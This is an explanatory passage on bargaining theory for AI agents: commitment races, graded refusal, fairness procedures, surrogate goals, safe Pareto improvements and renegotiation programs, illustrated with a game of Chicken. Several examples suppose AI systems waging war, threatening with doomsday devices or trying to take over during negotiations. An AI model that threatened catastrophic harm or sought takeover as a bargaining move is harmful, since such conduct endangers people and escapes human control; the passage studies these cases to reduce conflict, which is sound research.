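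An agent that commits to a procedure therefore faces the same dilemma as a yielding program. Giving way rewards opponents who committed early, but standing firm risks a crash. The Boomerang protocol avoids this dilemma if everyone uses it, because agents can claim their place first and think afterwards. The tentative period also prevents the high-pressure sales tactic of making an offer that expires before the other side has had time to think about it.

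Agents may be able to wait more safely if they limit what they learn in the meantime. DiGiovanni sees no obvious reason why every kind of information about the other side should be harmful. Bob might lose by learning Alice's demand, but not by learning that she has offered to limit the damage if negotiations fail. Kokotajlo similarly suggested that AI systems could study bargaining in general while putting off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to. But an opponent who predicts that such a system will eventually give way can still commit before the system has finished thinking.

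## Fair demands with graded refusal

Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races lies between always giving way to a committed opponent and always standing firm. The agent decides what division would be fair and accepts any demand that leaves it at least its fair share. It refuses greedier demands at random, just often enough that the opponent can't expect to gain more from them than from a fair demand.

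### How often to refuse

Yudkowsky explained the policy using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer wants to keep $6. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects 6*p* dollars, which is less than $5 when *p* is below 5/6. The responder therefore accepts with a probability just under 5/6. For any larger demand of *x* dollars, the acceptance probability must be below 5/*x*.

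| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts (just under) | Proposer expects (just under) | Responder expects | Responder's payoff from always accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

This policy costs the responder 67 cents on average when the proposer demands $6. Refusing every unfair offer would deter greed more strongly, but it would cost the responder $4 each time. The proposer can't get around the policy by committing earlier, because the responder considers only the size of the demand.

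In the running example, each driver gets 3 if both Swerve, and a driver who Dares against a Swerve gets 4. Suppose B answers a Dare with a Dare with probability *d*. A expects 4(1 − *d*) from Daring, which is less than 3 if *d* is above 1/4. So B should answer slightly more than a quarter of Dares with a Dare. Against a driver who Dares anyway, B expects about 0.75, compared with 1 from always Swerving and 0 from always Daring back.

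In an earlier calculation, firm commitments stopped being advantageous once a quarter of drivers always resisted them. Graded refusal deters such commitments equally well if every driver resists a quarter of the time. Each driver then loses a quarter of a point on average against a firm opponent, instead of some losing a whole point and the rest nothing. If opponents can read a driver's policy before they commit, the driver's refusals also protect that driver, who is then less tempted to leave the resisting to others.

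Graded refusal gets about a quarter of a point less than always Swerving against opponents who Dare no matter what, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many opponents respond to it. Suppose a share *k* of opponents always Dare, while the rest read the driver's policy and choose their best reply. A driver who always Swerves gets 1 against every opponent. Graded refusal yields an average of about 0.75*k* + 3(1 − *k*), which is better than always Swerving unless *k* is above 8/9. Always answering a Dare with a Dare yields 3(1 − *k*), which is better than always Swerving only if *k* is below 2/3.

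The refusals must be unpredictable, because if A could learn B's random choice in advance, A would Dare only when B was going to Swerve. B must also carry out a refusal even when it has become pointless. The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme case in 1984. A man enslaves his only companion on an island by threatening to blow them both up. The companion escapes by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and lets the man see this. One day the man forgets and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut. The companion ignores him, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one.

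### Two sides that both mean to be fair

Graded refusal works smoothly when both sides agree on what is fair. Suppose instead that the drivers meet on a hill, and A believes that uphill traffic has priority while B believes that downhill traffic does. Neither is trying to take advantage of the other, but each thinks that a fair outcome gives them 4 and the other driver 1. To hold the other to 1, each must answer a Dare with a Dare three quarters of the time. If both do this independently, they crash in nine meetings out of sixteen, more than twice as often as in the mixed equilibrium.

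On a level road, the drivers' positions are identical, so any standard impartial rule would have both Swerve. When the positions differ, impartial rules can lead to different outcomes, as in the games that Stastny and colleagues describe. Two of the best-known rules do so even in a very simple case.

Suppose A and B are dividing a dollar and get nothing if they don't agree. B's payoff, *u*₂, is B's share. A's payoff, *u*₁, is the square root of A's share, so the first few cents matter most to A. The efficient divisions all satisfy *u*₂ = 1 − *u*₁².

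- The *Nash bargaining solution* maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. Here the product is *u*₁(1 − *u*₁²), which is largest when *u*₁ is 1/√3. A gets about 0.577 and B gets 0.667.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* looks at the most that each player could gain without leaving the other worse off than having no deal, and gives both the same fraction of that maximum. Here both maximums are 1, so *u*₁ = 1 − *u*₁², and each gets about 0.618.

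Each rule has a respectable argument for it. Removing options that Nash's rule wouldn't have selected doesn't change its outcome. Improving a player's opportunities never leaves that player worse off under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but it can under Nash's.

A does better under Kalai–Smorodinsky and B under Nash. If each insists on the rule that favors them, A demands a payoff of 0.618 and B demands 0.667, but giving A 0.618 leaves only 0.618 for B. In money, A demands 38 cents and B is willing to give 33. Because of this five-cent gap, they lose the whole dollar.

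In Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem*, this disagreement leads two AI systems to war. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same pair of rules to show that cooperation can fail even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent.

Graded refusal makes this clash much less likely. If A proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky division, B thinks A would get 0.618 instead of a fair 0.577, so B accepts with probability 0.577/0.618, or about 93%. That leaves a 7% chance of refusal, which is tolerable when a dollar is at stake but may be too high when refusal means war.

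### Falling back to worse offers

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a remedy that doesn't rely on chance. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that can read each other's code. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Suppose you think (12, 12) is fair, with your payoff first, but the other agent thinks (11, 13) is. Accepting (11, 13) gives others a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor them, but if you refuse to compromise, you both get 8.

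But you can safely accept (10, 11). You get 2 more than you would by fighting, while the other agent gets less than the 12 it could have had by accepting your standard, so it gains nothing from its own. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under the one you consider fair.

Each agent can prepare a list of such offers. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the list begins with the fair outcome, (100, 100), and continues with (98, 99) and (96, 98). At each step, the agent making the list loses 2 points and the other agent loses 1. The other agent makes a similar list starting from its own idea of fairness, and they settle where the lists meet. If the offers become too lopsided, an agent can stop and fall back on what it would get without cooperation.

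Suppose A makes the list above and B thinks (96, 104) is fair. B's list continues with (95, 102), (94, 100), (93, 98) and (92, 96). A's fifth offer is also (92, 96), so they settle there. The next table shows what happens if B starts from other positions while A's list stays the same.

| What B calls fair (A, B) | Where the lists meet (A, B) |
|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| 96, 104 | 92, 96 |
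| 92, 108 | 84, 92 |

B can hurt A by exaggerating, but only by also hurting itself. For every extra 4 points B claims, it gets 4 fewer points.

An agent can gain by moving in the other direction. If A had started from (98, 102), the lists would have met at (94, 100), which is better for both than (92, 96). A doesn't do this because if other agents know it adjusts its idea of fairness to suit its opponents, they have a reason to exaggerate.

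The penalty must also leave the other side worse off, given its alternatives. Suppose a buyer insists on an unfairly low price for paperclips, and the seller responds by selling only half as many at that price. Yudkowsky warns that this does no good if the buyer can get the other half elsewhere on the same terms. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who could try one responder after another without losing anything would eventually keep $6, however many refused first.

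In reply to Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong suggested removing the penalty, so that each side would get what the other thought it deserved. In the example above, A would get 96 and B would get 100, which is better for both than (92, 96). In the dispute over the dollar, A would get the 33 cents that Nash's rule allows and B the 62 cents that Kalai–Smorodinsky allows, so they would waste only 5 cents.

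But what an agent claims would then affect only the other side's payoff. B could exaggerate as much as it liked, or threaten to, without losing anything. One reader pointed out that even a trace of spite would make B exaggerate. A small penalty fixes this. A larger one gives B a stronger reason to adopt A's standard, but wastes more when the disagreement is honest.

*Cooperative Oracles* generalizes this idea. Each player specifies the set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. Among the outcomes that everyone accepts, the procedure chooses one where no player could do better without another doing worse. If the players' sets satisfy a continuity condition, at least one outcome is acceptable to everyone.

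In one example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would each get 1 from full cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. Each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8, and for every point it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. They end up with about 0.77 each. Either player would have done better by accepting the other's terms and getting 0.8, but they still keep most of the gains from cooperation.

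Both versions need outcomes that are somewhat bad for both sides. A buyer and seller can reach one by trading less, but two drivers on a narrow road have only the four outcomes in the table. They can get something in between only by randomizing, as graded refusal does.

### Asking for slightly less

Bargainers can also make disagreements less harmful by leaving some slack in their demands. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes two agents who claim shares of a pie before either looks at the other's claim. If each claims 49%, the claims are compatible, and backup commitments can divide the remaining 2%. The slack protects them from small errors in guessing how much the other will claim.

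If each agent claims 51%, the claims overlap slightly. Each agent then penalizes the other by destroying anything the other has above 49%, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each penalty lowers the other agent's share and so prompts a further penalty in return, but the penalties shrink at each step and stop when both agents have 47%.

The second penalty is needed for the same reason as Yudkowsky's. If an agent only cut the other agent back to 49%, the other might as well claim 70%, in case its opponent asked for only 30%. With the second penalty, claiming 70% can leave it with less than 49%. Suppose B claims 70%, leaves A 30%, and punishes any shortfall at the same rate. If A claims 51% as before, B ends up with 28% and A with only 9%.

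A bad guess therefore still causes large losses. According to the essay, superintelligent agents are likely to guess well, but slack helps only if the parties know roughly how far apart their standards might be. In the dispute over the dollar, A and B would each need to ask for only about 2.5 cents less. If A instead thought an equal division of the money was fair, the gap would grow to 17 cents, and each would have to give up more than 8 cents.

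The author soon began to doubt the proposal. On 13 April 2025, they gave it a 75% chance of working. They worried that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, they described a more serious flaw. An agent could add an exception for "a rock with an ultimatum", meaning an opponent that has made itself as unresponsive as a rock. The agent would yield to such an opponent only if the opponent had committed without foreseeing the exception.

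Although this exception can't encourage anyone who didn't foresee it, agents that commit blindly to high demands will win if everybody adds it, and the race to commit may begin again. One reader replied that refusing a rock punishes whoever decided to become one. If most rocks were once greedy agents, others will learn to suspect and refuse all rocks. The author thought this might be a better account than their own, but became less sure that commitment races would end fairly.

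### A standard that doesn't reward threats

A fair division often depends on what would happen without a deal, so each side has a reason to make that outcome worse for the other. Suppose A fits an armored bumper that makes a crash worth −10 to B but leaves it worth 0 to A. Under the CoCo value, a rule for games in which players can pay each other, A gets a larger share because of the bumper. The rule divides the largest possible total equally, then adjusts the shares according to who would come out ahead if each tried to maximize their lead over the other.

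In the running example, the largest total is 6 and neither driver has an advantage, so each gets 3. With the bumper, A can Dare and finish 3 points ahead, since B would rather finish 3 points behind than 10. Half of this lead is added to A's share and subtracted from B's, so A now gets 4.5 and B gets 1.5.

In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called Diffractor proposed an alternative, the ROSE value, whose name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". It is the average of two imaginary games, one in which A has the initiative and one in which B does. When A has it, the reasoning goes as follows:

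1. A Dares. B's best reply is to Swerve, so A can count on 4.
2. B proposes that both Swerve instead, which raises the total from 5 to 6. B pays A 1 to bring A's payoff up to 4, and keeps 2.

When B has the initiative, the payoffs are reversed, so each driver gets 3 on average. The bumper makes no difference because B's best reply to a Dare is still to Swerve and get 1.

Diffractor also connected the rule to Yudkowsky's procedure. Each driver starts with a self-serving idea of fairness, in which they get 4 and the other gets 2, and refuses to let the other have more than 2. Both see that the result, (2, 2), is poor, so they move to the highest available total and share the gain equally.

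The ROSE value is threat-resistant but not threat-proof. A player gains nothing from being able to hurt the other regardless of what the other does, but can still gain from threatening to hurt them unless they cooperate. According to Diffractor, the reward for such a threat depends on how much the threatener stands to gain, not on how much the victim would suffer. This reduces the incentive to invent terrible threats but doesn't eliminate it.

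Adding another rule also gives the parties one more thing to disagree about. When players can't pay each other, some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions. The dispute over the dollar has only one, but it gives A about 44 cents, more than either Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky would, so A now has a new rule to insist on. In a footnote to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni says he is not especially excited about searching for more attractive impartial rules and thinks it matters more to deal with agents that have a reason to reject every impartial rule.

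### What the policy assumes about others

DiGiovanni's doubts about fair-minded agents apply to graded refusal even if everyone who wants a fair division agrees on which division is fair. He thinks such a policy depends on assuming either that virtually everyone adopts it or that the other side will adapt to it.

The policy prevents most crashes only if the first premise is nearly true. Suppose 10% of drivers always Dare and the rest use graded refusal. If drivers meet at random, 18% of meetings pair one driver of each kind, and a quarter of those end in a crash. Another 1% pair two drivers who always Dare, and all of those end in a crash. In total, about 5.5% of meetings end in a crash, which is far below the 25% of the ordinary game but would be alarming if a crash meant war.

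The risk is greater when demands are more extreme. In his 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems negotiating over what values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share no matter what. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Graded refusal would improve on the first system's absolute refusal, but that system would still have to refuse more than three times in eight to make the 80% demand unprofitable.

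Agents might all adopt the policy if each believed that its own choice settled what the others would choose, because they all reason alike. DiGiovanni doubts that they will be so similar, for the reasons given earlier. One reader of *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* replied that agents don't need to be alike to have a reason for restraint. An agent might read the other's code and see that it would refuse a high demand, or it might expect most agents to accept only a roughly fair division. (Even splits are common in laboratory bargaining, as a later section describes.)

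DiGiovanni agreed that both considerations matter, but noted that the first also helps greedy agents. If an agent should moderate its demand when it sees that the other will refuse anything unfair, it should also give way when it sees that the other will refuse anything less than 80%. And if some agents may already have committed to high demands, insisting on fairness with everyone is risky.

The second premise is that the other side will adapt. If it does, graded refusal works, but always Daring works even better. In the earlier population, a share *k* of opponents always Dare and the rest choose their best reply to the driver's policy. A driver who uses graded refusal gets about 3 against opponents who adapt and 0.75 against those who don't. A driver who always Dares gets 4 against those who adapt and 0 against those who don't, and so does better overall if *k* is below 4/7. An agent that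 is confident its opponents will adapt therefore has a reason to stop being fair, and its opponents can reason the same way about it.

Yudkowsky would answer that a sane agent doesn't simply give way to a firm opponent. If the agents who adapted also refused a quarter of Dares, always Daring would earn slightly less than 3 from them and would no longer be tempting. But this answer works only if most agents use graded refusal, which was the first premise.

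Another critic described a proposer that tries to shape the responder's policy. This proposer thinks it should keep $7, and punishes responders according to how far their idea of fairness is from its own. A responder that adapted to this would change its standard from $5 to $7. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would not reward such attempts to outsmart each other. The critic agreed that an agent could follow that policy, but saw it as another, higher-level idea of fairness and asked why most agents would share it.

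Kokotajlo distinguishes being exploited from being hurt. Nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, because exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. But others can still hurt it, and some may have committed to doing so before they knew how it would respond. Similarly, graded refusal can make greed unprofitable on average, but it can't ensure that greedy agents find this out before they commit.

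### Opting out of the procedure

Yudkowsky's lists of offers reduce the damage when standards differ, but both sides have to take part. DiGiovanni gives an example in which one side has a reason not to. Friendly is an AI that shares human values, and Clippy is one that doesn't. Clippy opts out because it is very confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure, and it wouldn't mind a conflict much anyway. It also worries that under the procedure Friendly might make a more aggressive demand, knowing that the worst conflict was ruled out.

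Suppose Clippy would demand 80% if it opted out and expects 45% from the procedure. If conflict is worth nothing to Clippy, opting out is better when Friendly is more than 56% likely to back down. If Clippy values conflict as much as a 20% share, the threshold falls to 42%. Clippy acts on its own beliefs about Friendly, though DiGiovanni suspects they would be wrong.

The procedure discourages exaggeration once both sides have joined, as the table of offers showed, but Clippy worries about the demand Friendly would bring to the procedure. Friendly could promise to ask for no more if Clippy joins than if Clippy stays out. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence, and it also matters for agreements to renegotiate after a clash. But Clippy can observe only one of these two demands. To trust the promise, it would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had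 refused to join, perhaps after a long period in which many other things could have influenced Friendly's decision.

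## Agreements that make a clash less costly

Two countries that can't agree on a border might still agree not to destroy each other's cities over it. Each can keep its demand, and they change only what happens if the demands clash, replacing war with something milder. Such an agreement is a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that, whatever their original strategies, leaves none of them worse off and sometimes leaves some better off.

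An SPI doesn't require the two sides to agree on what is fair. But it may have the same problem the drivers had at the outset. When a crash was less harmful to them, they Dared more often, and both ended up worse off.

### A stand-off instead of a war

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022) with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. If both demand it with armies, they fight a devastating war, whereas nobody gets hurt if both send only their leaders to demand it. But a country with an army can invade a country without one, so each is better off raising an army whatever the other does. Once both have armies, they face a game much like Chicken, in which demanding the desert corresponds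 to Dare.

Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative, Alice or Bob, whose judgment it trusts more than its own. Neither parliament can say how likely a war is. They can still improve on the result by giving both representatives the same two instructions:

- Don't raise an army.
- If both of you demand the desert, treat that outcome as if it were as bad as the war.

Alice and Bob now face a game with the same structure as before. If Alice would have demanded the desert and Bob would have refrained, we can expect them to do the same now. If both would have demanded it, they still will, but the result is a harmless stand-off. Both countries are better off in that case and no worse off in the others.

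The argument requires that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome when the representatives play a game *G*. A modified game *G*′ is an SPI on *G* if every player is certain to get at least as much from Π(*G*′) as from Π(*G*). The parliaments don't need to assign any probabilities. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends this reasoning to other choices between games. Someone deciding whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each would normally have to predict how they would play, but for some pairs of games, one is better however the players would resolve either of them.

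Aliceland's instructions must depend on Bobbesia giving the same ones, since otherwise Bobbesia could send an army into an undefended desert. Each country can submit a program that plays the modified game if the other program is identical and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such matching programs can sustain any SPI in equilibrium if the original game would give each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

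Sometimes one side can bring about an SPI alone. In another of their examples, two robots each choose one of two projects to work on and share a resource that Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 always gains by stealing some of it, so Robot 2 guards it closely, which slows down both. Robot 1's owner could make the guarding unnecessary by forbidding theft. But this might also change how strongly Robot 1 prefers one project to the other, and therefore which projects the robots choose. So the owner also tells Robot 1 to value each combination of projects as it would have with the theft and guarding. The robots should then choose the same projects as before and work on them more efficiently.

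Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that people often retaliate when someone's commitment forces a bad deal on them, but have no such reason to retaliate against a change that leaves them better off. An owner who alone can make commitments may therefore have reason to prefer such a change, even if committing to their favorite project seems to offer them more.

### Surrogate goals

SPIs grew out of an idea for dealing with threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a blog post the following year. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to its existing ones, so that threats will target this "honeypot" instead of anything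 it originally cared about.

Suppose a gang threatens to burn down a farmer's barn unless the farmer pays. The farmer comes to care about a scarecrow as much as about the barn, and is just as likely to pay to save it. The gang would rather burn a scarecrow because this carries less risk of prison, so it threatens the scarecrow instead. If the farmer refuses to pay and the gang burns the scarecrow, the loss is almost nothing by the farmer's original standards.

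DiGiovanni points out that the farmer doesn't strictly need a new goal and can simply respond to threats against the scarecrow as if they were threats against the barn. He calls this policy *concession equivalence*. The farmer becomes no better at resisting threats, so the gang has no reason to object.

However, the gang can be in a stronger position if it would lose less by carrying out its threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) measures this effect with the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose that the farmer loses *T* and the gang loses *C* if the threat is carried out, and that the farmer can pay a ransom *R* to prevent it. Paying leaves the farmer better off by *T* − *R* and the gang better off by *C* + *R*. The Nash solution is the ransom that maximizes the product of these gains, which is *R* = (*T* − *C*)/2. If burning the barn would lose the farmer 10 and the gang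 4, the ransom is 3. If the gang would lose only 2 by burning the scarecrow, and the farmer still treats the loss as 10, the ransom rises to 4.

The farmer therefore pays 1 more when they reach a deal, but avoids losing 10 when they don't. The surrogate is worthwhile only if bargaining would fail more than one time in eleven. The farmer can do better by choosing a surrogate that costs the gang almost as much to attack as the barn. If attacking it costs the gang 3.9, the ransom is 3.05, and the surrogate is worthwhile even if bargaining fails only one time in 200.

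Choosing such a surrogate requires knowing how the gang would weigh the two threats. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information of this kind as a main obstacle. If the farmer makes the scarecrow only slightly more attractive as a target and misjudges the gang's costs, the gang may still threaten the barn. A larger margin is safer but leads to a higher ransom. The gang may also want a larger margin if it isn't sure that the farmer really cares about the scarecrow.

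### Honoring a simulated conflict

Two sides can also agree to bargain as they otherwise would and, if bargaining fails, to simulate the war and accept its result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent. Suppose A and B are fighting over territory worth 100, A would win a war 60% of the time, and a war would do 30 worth of damage to each side. If they fight, A expects 30 and B expects 10. If they instead simulate the war by giving A a 60% chance of getting the territory and B a 40% chance, A expects 60 and B expects 40.

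When failure is worth 60 to A instead of 30, A has less reason to compromise. The agreement therefore includes a commitment to bargain as if failure would still lead to war. This keeps A's demands the same as before, so clashes don't become more frequent and B has no new opportunity to exploit A.

### Two drivers and a bettor

The drivers in the running example have no harmless version of Dare. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study a more flexible approach called a token game. Players first commit to letting the result of the token game determine what they really do. They then write down symbolic moves and reveal them at the same time. They might also agree to pay each other or to destroy some of their own money.

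By their theorems, none of these methods can produce an SPI that preserves the structure of our Chicken game. When both drivers Swerve, they already get the largest possible total, 6, so neither can get more than 3 without the other getting less. An SPI must therefore leave this outcome at 3, 3. To preserve the game's structure, it must also rescale each driver's payoffs evenly. Since these range from 0 to 4, compressing them around 3 would lower the payoff of 4, while stretching them would lower the payoffs of 0 and 1.

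The drivers can get around this with the help of an outsider:

1. They commit to Swerve on the road whatever happens, which gives them a total of 6.
2. Each writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a slip of paper, and they reveal the slips together.
3. They make payments so that each ends up with the payoff for those moves in the original table. Whatever is left of the 6 goes to a bettor who bought the right to it in advance.
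4. The drivers divide the bettor's purchase price equally.

The amount left for the bettor is 0 if both drivers wrote "Swerve", 1 if only one did, and 6 if neither did. A bettor who expects the drivers to play the mixed equilibrium values that amount at (0 + 1 + 1 + 6)/4 = 2. At that price, each driver gets an extra 1 whatever they write, so they have no reason to change what they write. Their expected payoffs rise from 2 to 3, and nobody crashes.

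The drivers must be able to pay each other and the bettor in something they value as directly as the payoffs in the table. They must not make any other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by committing to write "Dare". The bettor must have no influence on what they write, and they shouldn't learn the price until afterwards, because they could infer from it how likely the bettor thought a clash was. If no bettor is available, two separate pairs of drivers could exchange their leftovers instead.

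### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't require the new game to have the same structure as the old one. Each player submits a *renegotiation program*, which contains an ordinary bargaining program as its default and a list of improvements it would propose if the defaults clashed. The program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
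2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It compares the improvements that the two programs name for that outcome. If they are the same, it plays its part in the improvement.
4. If they differ, it does what its default would have done.

In the Scheduling Game described earlier, two such programs could respond to a clash over Slots 1 and 2 by moving the meeting to Slot 3. Similarly, in the 2026 agenda, the AI systems that demanded 50% and 80% keep their demands, but if these clash, both try to take over without using doomsday devices.

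A player can convert any program into one that renegotiates by keeping the original as the default. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or names a different improvement, the converted program acts as the original would. If both name the same improvement, neither player is worse off. The conversion therefore seems to have no downside, as long as the other side doesn't treat the converted program worse than the original. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain of this and choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff.

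### Choosing among improvements

Both drivers would prefer many outcomes to a crash, but A would most like to replace it with 4, 1 and B with 1, 4. If each driver's program specifies that driver's favorite, the two choices don't match and the drivers crash. Their original disagreement has become a disagreement about which SPI to use, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem.

Programs are more likely to agree if each names a set of acceptable outcomes. A selection rule then picks an outcome from the overlap, choosing one that no other outcome there beats for both programs. Suppose A accepts any improvement that gives B at most 1, and B accepts any that gives A at most 2. The best outcome in the overlap gives A 2 and B 1. As before, a lottery can produce in-between payoffs like this. A's set also includes the outcome that gives A 4 and B 1, in case B turns out to be more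 generous.

The drivers must use the same selection rule, but they have little reason to bargain over which one. If a rule favors one driver, the other can compensate by naming a smaller set.

Players can also disagree over other kinds of SPI. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made token-game SPIs much easier to find. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because players can use them to shift gains between themselves.

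### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues' main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, players will accept enough improvements to guarantee each of them at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In our Chicken game, the efficient outcomes run from (1, 4) through (3, 3) to (4, 1), so each player is guaranteed at least 1.

To see how the drivers reach it, suppose their programs would otherwise crash:

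- A adds every outcome that gives B exactly 1 and A at least 1.
- B adds every outcome that gives A exactly 1 and B at least 1.
- The additions overlap at 1, 1, which both prefer to a crash.

A can add these outcomes without letting B gain by clashing instead of giving in, because none of them gives B more than B would get by Swerving while A Dares. This is similar to Yudkowsky's principle of accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also loses by it.

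If the drivers have only the four original outcomes, they need the lottery described earlier to produce 1, 1, and so they still crash two times out of three. The agreement is safe only in the sense that a clash will be no worse for either side than surrendering. This is a modest benefit when a crash is one point worse than giving way, but a very large one when a crash means annihilation. If the players have some other way to produce 1, 1, like the meeting in Slot 3, they don't need to risk the worst outcome at all.

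A must choose what to add to its set based on the program it faces. Suppose A's original set would have led to an agreement on 2, 0.5 with one opponent. If A always added 1, 1, and this opponent also accepted it, the selection rule might choose it, and A would get 1 instead of 2. Against this opponent, A should add outcomes that give B exactly 1 and A at least 2, so that B does better than under the old agreement and A does no worse.

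### What the players must believe

The proof compares A's program with and without the added outcomes, against each opponent that A thinks possible. It shows that A is never worse off with them, given three assumptions:

- A program that never renegotiates treats a renegotiating program just as it would treat that program's default.
- If A adds the outcomes described above, B's program won't respond by removing anything from its own set. The only change it might make is to accept some of the same outcomes.
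- If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one the selection rule would have chosen, the new choice is also at least as good for both.

The first two concern A's beliefs about B, and the proof needs them because B's program can read A's. Suppose B's program would have agreed on 3, 3 with A's original program, but holds out for 1, 4 when it finds that A has added a fallback. If A refuses, they end up at 1, 1, and A has lost two points by adding the fallback.

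B would also lose two points, so DiGiovanni and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume B wouldn't do this. But the researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out a flaw, which DiGiovanni acknowledges in the 2026 agenda. A's program offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates, including one that has become more aggressive. If B isn't sure how A will respond, holding out for 1, 4 is less risky when failure is worth 1 than when it is worth 0. DiGiovanni says the algorithm needs reworking so that A offers the fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder because of it. He thinks this repair looks straightforward but hasn't confirmed it formally.

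Even when the assumptions hold, the players aren't guaranteed more than 1 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for programs that renegotiate repeatedly, where every round must improve on the last. Suppose A is almost certain that by the final round, B will let A have as much as 3.95. An efficient outcome that gives A 3.95 gives B 1.1, so A sees no reason to let B have more than 1.1, and approaches this limit in tiny steps. B believes the same about A and does the same. Each round is an improvement, but at the end neither has more than 1.1. We can bring the result as close to 1, 1 as we like by choosing suitable beliefs for the players. These beliefs are wrong, but they don't violate any of the assumptions.

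### When a milder clash raises demands

So far, renegotiation has improved the outcome for drivers whose strategies stay the same. But if the drivers know that a clash will lead to a payoff of 1, they are effectively playing a different game:

| | B Swerves | B Dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A Swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A Dares** | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |

Daring is now never worse than Swerving. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other driver Swerves, and the same 1 if the other Dares. If both drivers therefore always Dare, they each get 1, less than the 2 they expected in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. If they use the lottery to produce this payoff, they also crash two times out of three, up from one in four.

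If each player Dares with probability *q* in the new game, each has an expected payoff of 3 − *q* − *q*². The next table shows how much more often they can Dare before the agreement leaves them worse off than they would be without it.

| How often each driver Dares | Expected payoff | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the original game | 2.25 | 17% |
| 62% | 2.00 | 25% |
| 75% | 1.69 | 38% |
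| 100% | 1.00 | 67% |

The agreement is worth a quarter of a point to each driver if they don't change how often they Dare, but the gain disappears once they Dare about 62% of the time. The agreement is still an SPI, because an SPI only has to improve on the same strategies without the agreement. Insurance can cause a similar problem by making people less careful.

The other methods in this section avoid this problem by making sure that whoever sets the demands still fears a clash just as much. Alice and Bob treat the stand-off as a war, and the farmer would hate to lose the scarecrow. The bettor's scheme also gives each driver 1 when both choose Dare, but it raises every other payoff by 1. A driver facing a Dare then gets 2 for Swerve and 1 for Dare, so still has a reason to give way. Drivers who renegotiate need to choose their default programs as if a clash were still worth 0.

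### Two conditions on demands

B will be reluctant to join an agreement if joining makes A bolder. Clippy had the same worry about Friendly. Participation independence might have reassured Clippy, because it requires A to make the same demands it would have made if B had stayed out. The 2026 agenda also defines *foreknowledge independence*, which requires A to make the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that B wouldn't participate.

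DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side participates, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the other side wouldn't participate. This agent satisfies only participation independence.

The table above shows why the difference matters. If both drivers submit their programs at the same time, A can't react to B's decision to participate, so participation independence holds automatically. But A, expecting B to renegotiate, may submit a program that Dares. If B does the same, both get 1. Each is right to participate, since the other has already decided to Dare and a clash without renegotiation is worth 0. Yet both would have been better off if neither had heard of renegotiation. Foreknowledge independence would prevent this, because each driver would have to choose as if the other wouldn't renegotiate.

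Some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, though DiGiovanni says the exact argument for it is still unclear. One benefit he mentions is that if an AI system satisfies foreknowledge independence, giving it an SPI can't backfire against opponents who don't use SPIs. Without this property, it could backfire. For example, if A Dares only because it expects to renegotiate, it will crash into an opponent who Dares and won't renegotiate.

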